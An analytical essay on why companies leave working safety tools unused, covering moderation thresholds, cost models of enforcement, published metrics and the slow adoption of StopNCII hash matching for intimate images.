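# Why working safety tools go unused when using them costs the company

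## Safety tools and the ways they can go unused

A safety tool is any software or product setting that detects, blocks or limits harmful content or behaviour. Companies that run social networks, search engines and AI chatbots use these tools against scam advertisements, images of child sexual abuse, and sexual pictures posted without the consent of the person in them. On the largest platforms, the tools now make most of the detections. In 2016 Facebook relied mainly on reports from its users. Five years later, its systems found more than 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user had reported it, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021).

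How much harm a safety tool prevents depends on how the company uses it. People at the company choose where to run it, how certain it has to be before they act on a result, and what action they take. Those choices can reduce revenue, drive away users or take up engineering time. A company that uses a tool weakly can still truthfully say it has the technology.

### From detection to action

Companies use safety tools in much the same way whatever the harm. Software examines an item, such as a post, an advert, an account or a chatbot conversation, and returns a match or a score. The company compares the score with a confidence threshold, above which it acts. Enforcement is whatever the company does after detection, such as removing the item, refusing a request, banning an account or passing the case to a person. Finally, the company measures the results and publishes some of them.

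At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to reviewers, according to the company's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Engineers can therefore make the predictions much better without Meta removing any more posts.

The simplest detectors look for material that someone has already identified. Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image, called a hash, with the hashes of known abusive images. Cryptographic hashing, which finds only exact copies, produces a completely different hash if one pixel changes. A match therefore means the two files are almost certainly identical, but a cropped or recompressed copy goes undetected.

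Perceptual hashing tolerates small changes. A simplified example in Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator, starts by turning a picture grey, shrinking it and cutting it into 25 squares. Each square gets a 1 or a 0 depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average square, and the digits in a row form the hash: 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Suppose someone adds a small logo and two digits flip. An exact comparison fails, but the hashes still agree in 23 places out of 25. In general, an image $x$ matches if the database holds some hash $h'$ for which

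$$d(h(x), h') \le \varepsilon$$

where $h(x)$ is the hash of the image, $d$ is the distance between two hashes (here the share of digits that differ, 0.08) and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance the company accepts.

Even hash matching has a threshold, $\varepsilon$. A larger $\varepsilon$ catches more altered copies, but also more unrelated pictures with a similar pattern of light and dark. Ofcom points out that two near-identical photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. This technology is not new. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash for child abuse images, in 2009, and Meta released its own perceptual hash, PDQ, to the public in 2019.

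Hash matching cannot find an image that nobody has identified yet, so companies use classifiers for new material. These models score how likely content or an account is to break a rule. In a sample from Google's *Safety and content filters*, a chatbot's response scores 0.95 for dangerous content and 0.11 for harassment, and the filter blocks it because of the first score. Such scores measure likelihood, not severity. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though the second sentence describes something worse. A company that looks only at probability can act on the milder sentence and let the more severe one through.

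Image generators have similar filters before and after the model. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model screens the written request, a monitoring model checks the text and any uploaded photograph, and the same monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the system with prompts it designed to produce forbidden images. For sexual content, on one of its two new models, 10.4% of the prompts ended in a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% produced a violating picture that would have reached the user. For hateful content on the same model, 87.7% ended in a harmless picture and the safeguards blocked 11.9%. These prompts are much more hostile than ordinary traffic. Still, the blocking layers appear to provide most of the protection against sexual imagery, and a company that released a similar model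 without them would give up most of that protection.

### One thousand violating posts

Suppose 1,000 posts break a rule, and a classifier scores 900 of them above 50%, including 200 above 95%. If the company removes only posts that score above 95%, it removes 20% of the violations even though its classifier detected 90% of them.

The usual reason for setting a high threshold is to avoid false positives, which are lawful or harmless items that a tool wrongly marks as violations. Rosen, who was Facebook's vice-president of integrity, defended the company's "high threshold" for automatic removal by arguing that a lower one would take down posts by people describing or condemning hate speech they had encountered. Engineers describe this tradeoff in terms of precision, the share of flagged items that are violations, and recall, the share of violations that the tool flags. Raising the threshold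 normally improves precision and lowers recall.

The worry about mistakes is fair, but the error rate depends on whether mistakes are counted as a share of all posts or only of removals. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram. But in a statement that Social Media Today quoted, Meta put its precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Up to about one in ten removals on Facebook and one in eight on Instagram could therefore be mistakes.

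How a company handles the 700 violating posts scored between 50% and 95% therefore matters a good deal. Besides deleting posts, Facebook reduced the distribution of doubtful ones and sent some to reviewers, as Rosen wrote. If the scores are accurate as probabilities, which is harder to achieve when violations are rare, this band contains at most about 700 harmless posts, so at least about half of what a reviewer checked there would be violations. A company has a good argument for not deleting these posts automatically, but it needs a different argument for doing nothing with them, probably about the cost of reviewers.

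Accounts face a second threshold, a set number of strikes, or recorded violations, that leads to suspension. For most violations on Facebook, the first strike brings a warning, strikes two to six limit particular features, the seventh stops the user from posting for a day, and from the tenth onwards the ban on posting lasts 30 days, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*. Strikes expire after a year, and several removals made at once may count as one, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*, although posting child sexual exploitation content can close an account after one occurrence. A strike limit sets how many confirmed violations the company will tolerate.

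Published figures can make the gap between detection and action hard to see. Meta's proactive rate is the number of items it acted on before users reported them, divided by all the items it acted on. If users report ten of the posts still up in the earlier example of 1,000, and reviewers remove them, the company has taken down 210 posts, 200 of them before any user report. Its proactive rate is then 95%, though 790 violating posts remain online. Meta's *Proactive rate*, the page that defines the measure, warns that it leaves out violations the company never detected. Likewise, Meta removed over 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained, but neither figure measures how many scam adverts ran.

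Prevalence, the share of all content views that go to violating material, is a better measure of what users see. Rosen wanted the public to judge Facebook by it, and put hate speech at about 0.05% of views. But outsiders can't tell from prevalence how much of the remaining harm a lower threshold would have prevented, because they need the scores to work that out.

### What counts as an unused tool

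A safety tool is unused when four conditions hold together:

1. The tool existed at the time of the harm.
2. It worked well enough for the action in question.
3. The company could have applied it, given the law, the design of the product and the cost.
4. The company did not apply it, or applied it weakly, acting on far fewer violations than the tool could reliably identify.

Most disputes will be about the second condition, because what counts as "well enough" depends on the action. A score of 60% is enough to have a person review a post, but not to delete it. Hash matching for intimate images seems to meet the condition. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) reports that the evidence suggests it is effective at detecting images shared without consent. A single number can help with the third condition. According to testimony in the Women and Equalities Committee's *Tackling non-consensual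 intimate image abuse* (2024), OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, needed 80 hours of engineering time to connect to StopNCII, a database of hashes that people make from their own intimate images.

The conditions do not include motive. A company may leave a tool unused to protect revenue, to protect privacy or free expression, or because nobody made it a priority. Showing which explanation applies requires evidence beyond the non-use itself.

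Several other failures look similar to the victim. Sometimes nobody has built the tool. In 2022, Ofcom found no shared hash database for fraudulent advertisements, though it thought one was feasible. Sometimes users evade a tool that is running, for example by changing an image too slightly for people to notice but enough that its hash no longer matches. Sometimes the tool breaks, as in late 2025, when a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of false positives for a short time. Better engineering would help with all of these, but it would do little when a company already ignores a classifier's correct warnings.

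Companies can leave a tool unused in six ways, and each needs its own kind of proof.

| Form | What happens | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Not adopted | Other companies run the tool and this one never connects to it | Lists of participants, dates, integration costs |
| Left out at launch | A product ships without a safeguard that was available | Rival products that had it; the speed with which the company added it later |
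| Threshold set very high | The tool runs, but the company acts only on near-certain scores or after many strikes | Internal documents giving the scores and limits |
| Tested and set aside | A trial shows that the tool reduces harm, and the company does not roll it out | The trial results and a record of the decision |
| Flagged without action | The tool marks a case and nobody follows it up | Logs of the flag and of what came after |
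| Built and kept back | The company finishes a working tool and does not release it | Proof that it worked, and the reason for holding it |

A very high threshold is probably the hardest of these to see from outside, because the tool is running and the proactive rate may look excellent. In Britain, Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) proposes that a platform using hash matching for intimate images should keep a written record of how it balanced precision against recall, and should review that balance at least every six months.

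### Hard cases

Google lets developers who build on its Gemini models choose whether to block content with a high, medium or low probability of harm. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, these filters are off unless the developer turns them on. Google gives the model's "inherent safety" as the reason, and keeps its blocks on material that endangers children permanently on. Because Google chose the default, the adjustable filter could count as an unused tool even though customers can turn it on. But some developers have good reason to want it off, such as those writing dialogue for a violent video game. The fourth condition also requires violations that the model let through and the filter would have caught, and the settings alone do not show that there were any. This would be a case of non-use if tests showed that the model often failed where the filter succeeded.

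A scanner that covers public posts but skips private messages is harder to judge. Ofcom recommends hash matching for intimate images only where users communicate the content publicly, so a company that stops there has followed the code. With end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, the company would have to scan on the user's own device. Attackers could then extract parts of the hash function or the database from the installed software, a risk that Ofcom discussed in its 2022 overview. In that case, the third condition of the definition is at best doubtful. Where the company can already read messages on its servers, the technical obstacle is mostly gone and the main dispute is about privacy, on which reasonable people differ. It seems best to apply the definition to each part of a product separately. The scanner is in use on public posts, and deciding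 whether it is unused in messages requires separate evidence.

Some flagged content waits for a human reviewer. This can happen with hashes of intimate images that are unverified, meaning that the database operator has not checked the underlying picture. The *Explanatory memorandum* (2026) from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reports that respondents to Ofcom's consultation feared such hashes would catch innocent images. Ofcom therefore wants platforms to review the first match with an unverified hash. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) allows less human review where a company has high confidence in its matches and review would delay the takedown. A tool that sends flags to a review queue is still in use if somebody reviews them in time to make a difference. If reviews routinely come too late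 to prevent the harm, or nobody is doing them, the company has flagged content without acting on it, even if its written procedure requires a review. The acceptable wait has no fixed length, but it will be shorter for a threat of violence than for a spam advert.

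## How a company's incentives set the point at which a tool acts

A company has an incentive not to enforce its rules when it bears the cost of acting and other people bear most of the harm from not acting. For example, a platform that removes a fraudulent advertiser loses the advertiser's fees, but if it leaves the advertiser alone, the victims of the fraud bear most of the losses. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore demand more certainty before it acts than the victims would want.

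### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a classifier gives an accurate probability $p$ that an advertiser is fraudulent. Removing the advertiser costs the company $R$ in lost revenue, whether or not the advertiser is honest. Removing an honest one costs a further $F$, for example in handling an appeal and losing future business. Keeping a fraudster costs the company $L$ in refunds, complaints, fines or lost users, and keeping an honest advertiser costs nothing.

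The expected cost of removal is $R + (1-p)F$, and the expected cost of doing nothing is $pL$. The company saves money by removing the advertiser when

$$pL > R + (1-p)F, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{R+F}{L+F}$$

This is a special case of a standard result in machine learning. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the best threshold for any yes-or-no decision from the costs of its four possible outcomes.

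With the invented values $R = 90$, $F = 10$ and $L = 95$, the threshold is 100/105, or about 95%. Meta reportedly required the same certainty before it banned an advertiser for fraud.

The calculation is different for society as a whole. Suppose a fraudster who stays does 800 of harm to victims ($H$), and removing an honest advertiser costs everyone together 200 ($V$), including the company's own 100. The fraudster's fees drop out because they only move money from one party to another. Removal is worthwhile when $pH > (1-p)V$, so society's threshold is $V/(V+H)$, or 20%.

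When an advertiser has a 60% chance of being a fraud, on average leaving it up costs victims 480 and removing it costs everyone together 80. But removal costs the company 94 and doing nothing costs it 57, so the company leaves the advertiser up.

The company's threshold moves a long way when its costs change:

| Invented case | $R$ | $F$ | $L$ | Company's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 90 | 10 | 95 | 95.2% |
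| Mistakes carry no extra cost | 90 | 0 | 95 | 94.7% |
| Removal loses no revenue | 0 | 10 | 95 | 9.5% |
| Leaving a fraudster costs the company more | 90 | 10 | 390 | 25% |
| The company pays for all the harm | 90 | 10 | 800 | 12.3% |
| The advertiser spends twice as much | 180 | 10 | 95 | Never acts |

In the starting case, lost revenue keeps the threshold high. Companies usually defend high thresholds as protection against false positives, but removing the extra cost of mistakes lowers this one by only half a percentage point. Still, nobody can infer a company's motive from its threshold alone, because a company that lost no revenue from removals, but thought it 19 times as bad to remove an honest advertiser as to leave a fraudster, would also choose 95%.

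When $L$ is smaller than $R$, the formula gives a threshold above 100%. Every correct removal would then lose money, so the company would leave a fraudster in place even if a perfect detector had identified it, and better engineering can't change that. Elkan calls a set of costs reasonable only if a wrong decision costs more than the right one, and points out that when this fails for one class, the cheapest policy is to treat every case alike. The last row of the table also shows that the company may tolerate big spenders more than small ones, unless the cost of leaving them in place grows with their fees.

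One of Elkan's examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The bank is liable for fraud, so it loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%. An advertising platform with an equally good classifier could wait until the chance of fraud reaches 95%, because somebody else pays for the fraud.

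### How much of the harm the company should pay for

Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model the same conflict at the level of a whole platform. The platform charges firms for access to its users and chooses how hard to look for the harmful ones. Writing $r$ for the price, its profit is

$$\Pi(e) = (1-e)\lambda(r - \theta_b w) + (1-\lambda)(r - \theta_g w) - c(e)$$

Here $e$ is the share of harmful firms that the platform catches, $\lambda$ is the share of firms that are harmful, and $c(e)$ is the cost of checking. A harmful firm injures a user with probability $\theta_b$ and a safe one with probability $\theta_g$, and the platform pays damages $w$ for each injury. If $w$ is zero, profit falls as $e$ rises, so at any given price the platform does no checking. Checking can raise profit only if $\theta_b w > r$, which is the counterpart of $L > R$.

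The case for platform liability depends on fraudsters being out of a court's reach or having too little money to pay their victims. If fraudsters had to compensate victims in full, they would stay away, and nobody would need to charge the platform.

The platform also should not necessarily pay for all of the remaining harm. In the table, a company that pays the full 800 removes advertisers at 12.3%, well below society's 20%, because it bears the whole cost of fraud but only half the cost of wrongful removals. An $L$ of 490 would make the two thresholds equal. Hua and Spier similarly find that the best level of liability may be lower than the uncompensated harm, since a platform facing large payouts can check too aggressively.

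In their model, a platform also cannot charge detected offenders a higher price instead of blocking them. They note that if it could, it would have more reason to keep harmful firms. In the threshold formula, the surcharge would raise $R$ for the advertisers under most suspicion.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats each advertiser separately and allows only two actions. A company can also send the case to a reviewer, ask for identity documents or limit the advertiser's reach. Where these cost less than removal, they make sense at lower probabilities of fraud. Removing fraudsters quickly also means fewer will sign up, a benefit the formula leaves out because it counts only the costs of a single decision.

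$L$ should include reputation and the long-run loss of users, but both are hard to estimate. A company already knows what an advertiser pays, but it may take years to find out how many people stopped trusting its adverts, and it may never connect their departure to a particular threshold. The formula leaves out staff values because it describes a company that cares only about money. In a real company, employees may remove fraudsters at a loss because they think it is right, and executives may accept that. Evidence is needed to tell how closely a real company resembles the one in the formula.

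### When moderation brings in users

For ordinary posts, removal may not reduce revenue, because people dislike reading abuse and may join a platform that takes it down. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022) model this possibility in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*. They place users on a scale from 0 to 1 according to how extreme their posts are. Reading is worth up to $v$ to each user, but every post more extreme than the user's own makes it less enjoyable. Posting is worth $\alpha x$ to a user at point $x$, so the most extreme users get the most from it. The platform picks a cut-off and removes everything above it.

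A platform funded by advertising earns a fixed amount per user, so it has a selfish reason to moderate when doing so brings in more users. In Liu and colleagues' model, it moderates if $\alpha < \sqrt{2v}$, and then sets the cut-off at $\sqrt{2v}$. With $v = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, values they use in an illustration, their formulas imply that an unmoderated platform attracts 47% of potential users. Removing everything above 0.71 drives out the most extreme users but attracts enough milder ones to raise the total to 71%.

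On the same numbers, a planner maximising users' welfare would set the cut-off at 0.61. A subscription platform would set it at 0.41, using cleaner content and a lower fee to attract milder users. For users' welfare, then, the advertising platform is too lax and the subscription platform too strict. Both kinds of platform also moderate in some conditions where the planner would not moderate at all, so profit does not always push towards too little moderation.

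Suppose the model's detector makes mistakes. It removes a post above the cut-off with probability $\tfrac12 + k$ and wrongly removes one below it with probability $\tfrac12 - k$, so $k = \tfrac12$ is perfect. If a better detector costs nothing, a subscription platform always wants the perfect one, but an advertising platform may still prefer a worse one.

An advertising platform prefers an imperfect detector when users don't much mind having a post removed. Some extreme users stay because their posts sometimes get through, and the platform can show them adverts. Beyond a certain accuracy, improving the detector drives away more extreme users than it attracts moderate ones. When users mind removal a great deal, wrongful removals drive away too many moderate users, so the platform prefers perfect accuracy.

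The result is suggestive at most, because part of the proof rests on numerical searches and the model holds only if advertisers care little about how extreme the content is. Liu and colleagues also compared the written policies of 103 platforms and found that those funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive rules than those funded by subscription. This fits the model, but written rules are weak evidence of how platforms enforce them.

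### An experiment on hiding toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic content keeps people on a platform. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter adverts, to install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter (now X) and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from 391 of them, chosen at random. It hid anything with a toxicity score above 0.3, roughly the level at which three in ten human raters would call a text toxic. The researchers did not announce the change, which lasted six weeks.

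The extension hid about 7% of what the platforms tried to show, and the average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73%. Participants spent 9.2% less time on Facebook, or 1.3 minutes a day, and the number of adverts on offer to each user fell by 27%. On Twitter, the number of adverts fell by 6%, and time spent did not change significantly. Participants spent 22% more time on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing, mostly on other social media such as Reddit.

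In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, so a platform can gain attention from content that makes its users worse off.

For a platform, the study in effect estimates $R$, and the estimate is above zero. But 0.3 is a low threshold that catches a lot of ordinary rudeness, and a company that removed only threats and slurs would probably lose much less. The study also followed people who already used these sites, so it could not detect the milder users who, in the model of Liu and colleagues, would join a cleaner platform. Likewise, a company that runs short trials on its existing users will see the lost minutes straight away but may miss the new users altogether.

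A platform that hides toxic posts does not necessarily make its readers better off, either. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with 664 users in which hiding toxic content raised a combined measure of anxiety and depression symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, possibly because it left people lonelier. The targets of abuse may still benefit, but $H$ is much harder to estimate for toxic posts than for scams.

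### Competition

The extra time on other websites hints that any company that enforces alone can lose users. Rivals sometimes try to attract them. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) lists Gab, Parler, Truth Social and several others as platforms that tried to draw users from Twitter or take in communities it had banned.

Sasaki and Langbort (2024), in *Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms*, work out how strict a dominant platform can be before a popular news source leaves for a smaller rival. In their model, the dominant platform limits how often the source may mislead people, and the rival sets no limit. The source uses whichever platform lets it persuade more people, and if it leaves, some of its followers go with it.

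In an invented example, the source persuades 20 of its 100 followers if it never misleads them, and 50 if it misleads them as often as they will tolerate. If 30 followers would move with it, it would persuade only 15 on the rival platform, so it stays even under a total ban on misleading posts. If 60 would move, it would persuade 30 there, so the dominant platform can restrict it only as long as it still persuades at least 30. If all 100 would move, any limit would make it leave.

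A large platform with loyal users can therefore enforce more strictly than one whose users would readily switch. Sasaki and Langbort add that if people use both platforms at once, the dominant platform may not lose any users when the source leaves, though some competition remains because people's time is limited.

Competition raises $R$ in the threshold formula, because a company that removes one account may also lose users who follow it to a competitor. Competition can also weaken the public case for one platform acting alone. If half of a fraudster's harm moves to another platform, removal prevents 400 of harm instead of 800, and society's threshold rises from 20% to 33%. A rule that binds every platform at once eases both problems, because neither the fraudster nor the users can move to a laxer one.

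### Growth is easier to measure than harm

The people who set thresholds also have their own targets. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when an employer wants two things from a worker but can measure only one. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect the teacher to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

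In the formal version, an hour on either task takes the same effort, so the worker spends every hour on whichever task pays more. If the employer can't reward the unmeasured task, any bonus for the measured one draws effort away from it. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

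Online companies seem to fit this description well, although Holmstrom and Milgrom drew their examples from schools, factories and building work. A company can count minutes of use and advertising revenue every day. Harm is harder to count because many victims never report a scam, and when a tool prevents a scam there is no victim to report it. A team whose bonuses depend on growth may neglect safety without anyone deciding that it is unimportant. Better measures of harm, such as the prevalence figures that Rosen favoured at Facebook, would reduce the problem.

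Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with stronger bonuses, and the other tasks to someone else, which supports having a separate safety team. Separating the teams makes little difference, however, if the safety team needs the growth team's permission to act, or if it works under a revenue guardrail, an internal limit on how much income its actions may cost. If the limit is 900 and each advertiser brings in 90, the team can remove only ten advertisers, even if it is certain that fifty are fraudulent.

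### The case that safety pays

This arguably exaggerates the conflict. Advertisers do not want their brands next to abuse, users leave platforms they find unpleasant, and companies spend a lot on moderation. In 2019 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the company's planned spending at $3.7 billion, about 5% of revenue, according to Liu and colleagues. If losing trust costs the company enough, $L$ far exceeds $R$ and the company will choose a low threshold without outside pressure.

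Advertisers' behaviour gives this argument only limited support. Many of them voiced concern about their brands after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues report that the average price of a thousand advert views there fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 by 2024. Many things affect advertising prices, so this evidence is anecdotal, but the drop doesn't look like a lasting penalty.

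Customers can put more pressure on a company when they see the danger and bear the loss themselves. Hua and Spier extend their model to online shops, where the risk of a dangerous product lowers what buyers will pay and so cuts the platform's income. If buyers bear all the harm and can observe how carefully the platform checks its sellers, holding the platform liable is unnecessary and may even do damage. The argument is weaker when users can't see the checking, as is normally the case with a confidence threshold. It is weakest when the victim is not a customer at all, such as someone whose intimate pictures appear on a website they have never used.

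## Hash matching for intimate images that companies did not adopt or keep up

Since late 2021, adults have had a tool, StopNCII (short for "stop nonconsensual intimate imagery"), that can block their intimate pictures on several websites at once, whether or not they have accounts there. SWGfL, a British charity that runs a helpline for victims, built it with Meta and lets other companies connect to it. TikTok took about a year to join, Microsoft's search engine Bing took nearly three years, and X took almost four.

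### From a victim's phone to a shared list

A person who wants to protect a picture selects it on the StopNCII website, which computes the hash on the person's phone or computer. The picture stays there, and only the hash goes to StopNCII and the participating companies, which compare it with the hashes of images that people upload. Users must be the person in the picture, must have been at least 18 at the time, and must still have the file, according to the site's homepage, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*.

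David Wright, SWGfL's chief executive, told the British parliament's Women and Equalities Committee in November 2024 that a match starts the platform's ordinary moderation process, which may be automated or human. A match does not automatically lead to removal. If the platform confirms that the image is intimate and was shared without consent, it marks the hash as verified, and every other participant can see the mark.

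This review step addresses much of the worry that people will add lawful images to the list. StopNCII cannot check for them because it never receives the pictures. Someone could hash a news photograph of a politician, but a reviewer at the first platform to find a match would see what it was and could leave it up. Reviewing takes time, which is hard on real victims, but one platform's check can speed up the decision at the others.

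Altered copies are a bigger problem for videos than for photographs. StopNCII uses two perceptual hashes for photographs, PhotoDNA and PDQ, which can still match an image after small edits. For videos it uses cryptographic hashing, which matches only identical files, so Wright advises people to hash every version of a video they have. Even then, an abuser who trims a second from the clip will avoid a match.

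The tool also depends on the victim having a copy. A person whose partner filmed them secretly may have nothing to hash. Survivors of such abuse told STV News that they still had to search the internet for evidence (*Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*). StopNCII also accepts AI-generated fakes, but the victim has to find a new fake before it can be hashed. Platforms could take over some of this work by sharing hashes of images they have already removed. Meta planned to start doing so "soon", according to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025).

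### What the match counts show

By November 2024, people had created about 970,000 hashes, and StopNCII had recorded about 22,000 cases in which one of them blocked an image. By September 2025, SWGfL put the totals at 1.8 million images and over 32,000 prevented shares. Both sets of figures work out to roughly two blocked images for every hundred hashes.

The figure of two in a hundred is not a success rate. Many people use StopNCII because a blackmailer has threatened them. Some blackmailers never carry out the threat, and others post the images on sites that do not participate.

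The count also seems to leave out most of the matches on Bing. Courtney Gregoire, Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, told the same committee hearing that Bing had used the hashes to take down over 350,000 images in six months. Microsoft was still working out how to report its matches to StopNCII. Many of those images were probably copies of one another. At Google, 90% of the intimate images that people reported had duplicates, usually about 30. If the same was true of Bing, 350,000 removals would be roughly 12,000 different pictures.

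None of these figures measures how many images would have spread without the tool. For photographs, though, the claim that needs proof is the fairly modest one that a platform can recognise a file it has been told about. Companies had been doing this with child abuse images for more than a decade.

### Who joined, and when

| By | Services that had joined since the previous date |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Facebook, Instagram |
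| December 2022 | TikTok, Bumble |
| Late 2023 | OnlyFans, Reddit, Threads, Snap, Aylo (which owns Pornhub) |
| November 2024 | Microsoft Bing, Niantic, PlayHouse, RedGIFs, Bitly |
| November 2025 | Patreon, Vivastreet, X, Bluesky, F2F |

Early in 2025 the committee counted 13 participating platforms and urged Google and others to join "urgently", in a passage that SWGfL quotes. SWGfL's November 2025 list has 17 services but does not include Google, which had announced two months earlier that it would start using the hashes. In October 2026, soon after its hash-matching code took effect, Ofcom reported in *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) that several services were implementing StopNCII.

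Two companies have dropped off StopNCII's partner list. Bumble, a dating app, joined in 2022 but was not among the 12 partners that SWGfL named in November 2024. Niantic, which made Pokémon Go, dropped off during 2025, the year it sold its games business. A company's absence is weak evidence that it let the tool lapse, since it may have left the partnership for some other reason. The list may also undercount the companies that use the hashes, because two suppliers of moderation software, Resolver and SafetyKit, offer StopNCII matching to their clients.

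The list is even less informative about where each company runs the tool. It names Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but not WhatsApp, Meta's end-to-end encrypted messaging service. Bing is the only Microsoft service listed. X appears as a single service, so a user can't tell whether it checks private messages as well as public posts, a difference that could matter a lot to a victim. Companies can also join as StopNCII's *Approved Participants*, who use the hashes and are publicly listed but have only light involvement in the programme.

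### Google's reasons for staying out

Google's absence from StopNCII mattered more than most companies'. Sophie Mortimer, who manages SWGfL's helpline, told the committee that Google handles over 90% of search traffic and that many victims' images circulate under their full names. A search engine can also delist images on websites that would never join StopNCII. The images stay on those websites, but far fewer people will come across them. In one case, a man extorted images from more than 200 people. SWGfL reported 162,000 of the images, and 4,000 were still online nearly three years after a court sentenced him.

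In April 2024 Google told British lawmakers that it had "policy and practical concerns about the interoperability of the database", according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025). Gail Kent, a government affairs director at Google, argued at the November hearing that a hash comes without context, whereas victims who used Google's own form supplied the web addresses and the search terms that had led to the image. Google could then remove duplicates, clean up the results of similar searches and push down sites that repeatedly hosted such material. Kent also worried about false positives, such as a picture of a portcullis or of a current event that somebody wanted to suppress.

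The form does some things that a hash can't, but that seems a poor reason to ignore the hashes. When a search engine finds a match in its index, it already has the image's address and can remove the image, though without the search terms it can't clean up related searches as well. Google could also have had a person check each match first, and a reviewer would have recognised a portcullis.

Bing faced the same uncertainty. Gregoire said that Microsoft chose to trust SWGfL's contact with victims and treat each hash as a report of a nonconsensual image, while keeping the option of extra checks. When the committee asked how many false positives there were, neither company had a figure. Gregoire said that 50% to 60% of the content people reported to Microsoft was "unactionable", in some cases because bots were reporting real news to get it taken down. That figure describes Microsoft's open reporting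 forms, where a bot can file the same complaint repeatedly, so it is a poor guide to how many bad hashes StopNCII holds.

Bing was using the list by September 2024, so from then on Google's failure to join counts as leaving a working tool unused. Before that, Google could reasonably argue that a system built for social media might not suit search. Google was also removing images that victims reported, so by not joining it gave up the chance to catch images that victims had not yet found.

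Google changed its position in September 2025. In *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search*, it promised to begin using the hashes "over the next few months", and gave as one reason that survivors wanted less of the burden to fall on them. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by The Star, that Google would not immediately appear on the partner list. In the same article, a Google spokesperson said that the company was testing the technology and that adoption would mean changing its processes and infrastructure over time. Google, which indexes trillions of pages, would therefore probably need far more than the 80 hours of engineering that OnlyFans needed, though it is also much better able to pay for the work.

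Pinterest had a better excuse for not joining StopNCII. It told the committee that its filters for sexually explicit content were adequate. A site that bans all such content doesn't have to work out who consented, so a good classifier gives it much of the same protection. Wright objected, correctly, that an image can be intimate without being explicit, as when a woman who normally wears a hijab appears without one. But according to its homepage, StopNCII is for images that show nudity, partial nudity or a sexual act, so joining would apparently not have helped that woman. A hash would still help Pinterest catch explicit pictures that its classifier misses. X can't rely on a general ban because it allows consensual pornography.

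Lost revenue doesn't seem to explain much of this. In the threshold formula, $R$ is close to zero when a search engine removes one private photograph. But $L$, the cost to the company of leaving the photograph up, may also be close to zero, because the victim is usually not a paying customer and had little legal leverage. When the company loses so little either way, even a modest engineering project can wait for years. Wright attributed the slow uptake to companies putting regulated harms first, which he thought was right.

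### Why child abuse images came first

The hash databases for intimate images and child abuse images are not very different in size. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them taken down, holds more than 3 million hashes, according to *Highlights of the year*. But companies started matching child abuse images much earlier than intimate images, and many more companies do it.

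They have also put more work into making their systems compatible. Google and Meta use different formats for video hashes, which made it harder to check uploads against the database at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child abuse images. NCMEC and Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection software, rehashed more than 220,000 known videos to fit both companies' systems, according to the industry's Tech Coalition in *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*. Google's "interoperability" concern about StopNCII may have been about something else, but companies can evidently solve such problems when they prioritize them.

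The most obvious difference is legal. Child abuse images are illegal to possess, view or distribute. Wright pointed out in *Supplementary written evidence submitted by David Wright CBE, CEO SWGfL* (December 2024) that for intimate images of adults, British law made the sharing a crime but not the image itself. Platforms therefore had to judge each case. Internet providers, which block access to child abuse sites, told SWGfL that they could not do the same for adult victims because the content was not illegal.

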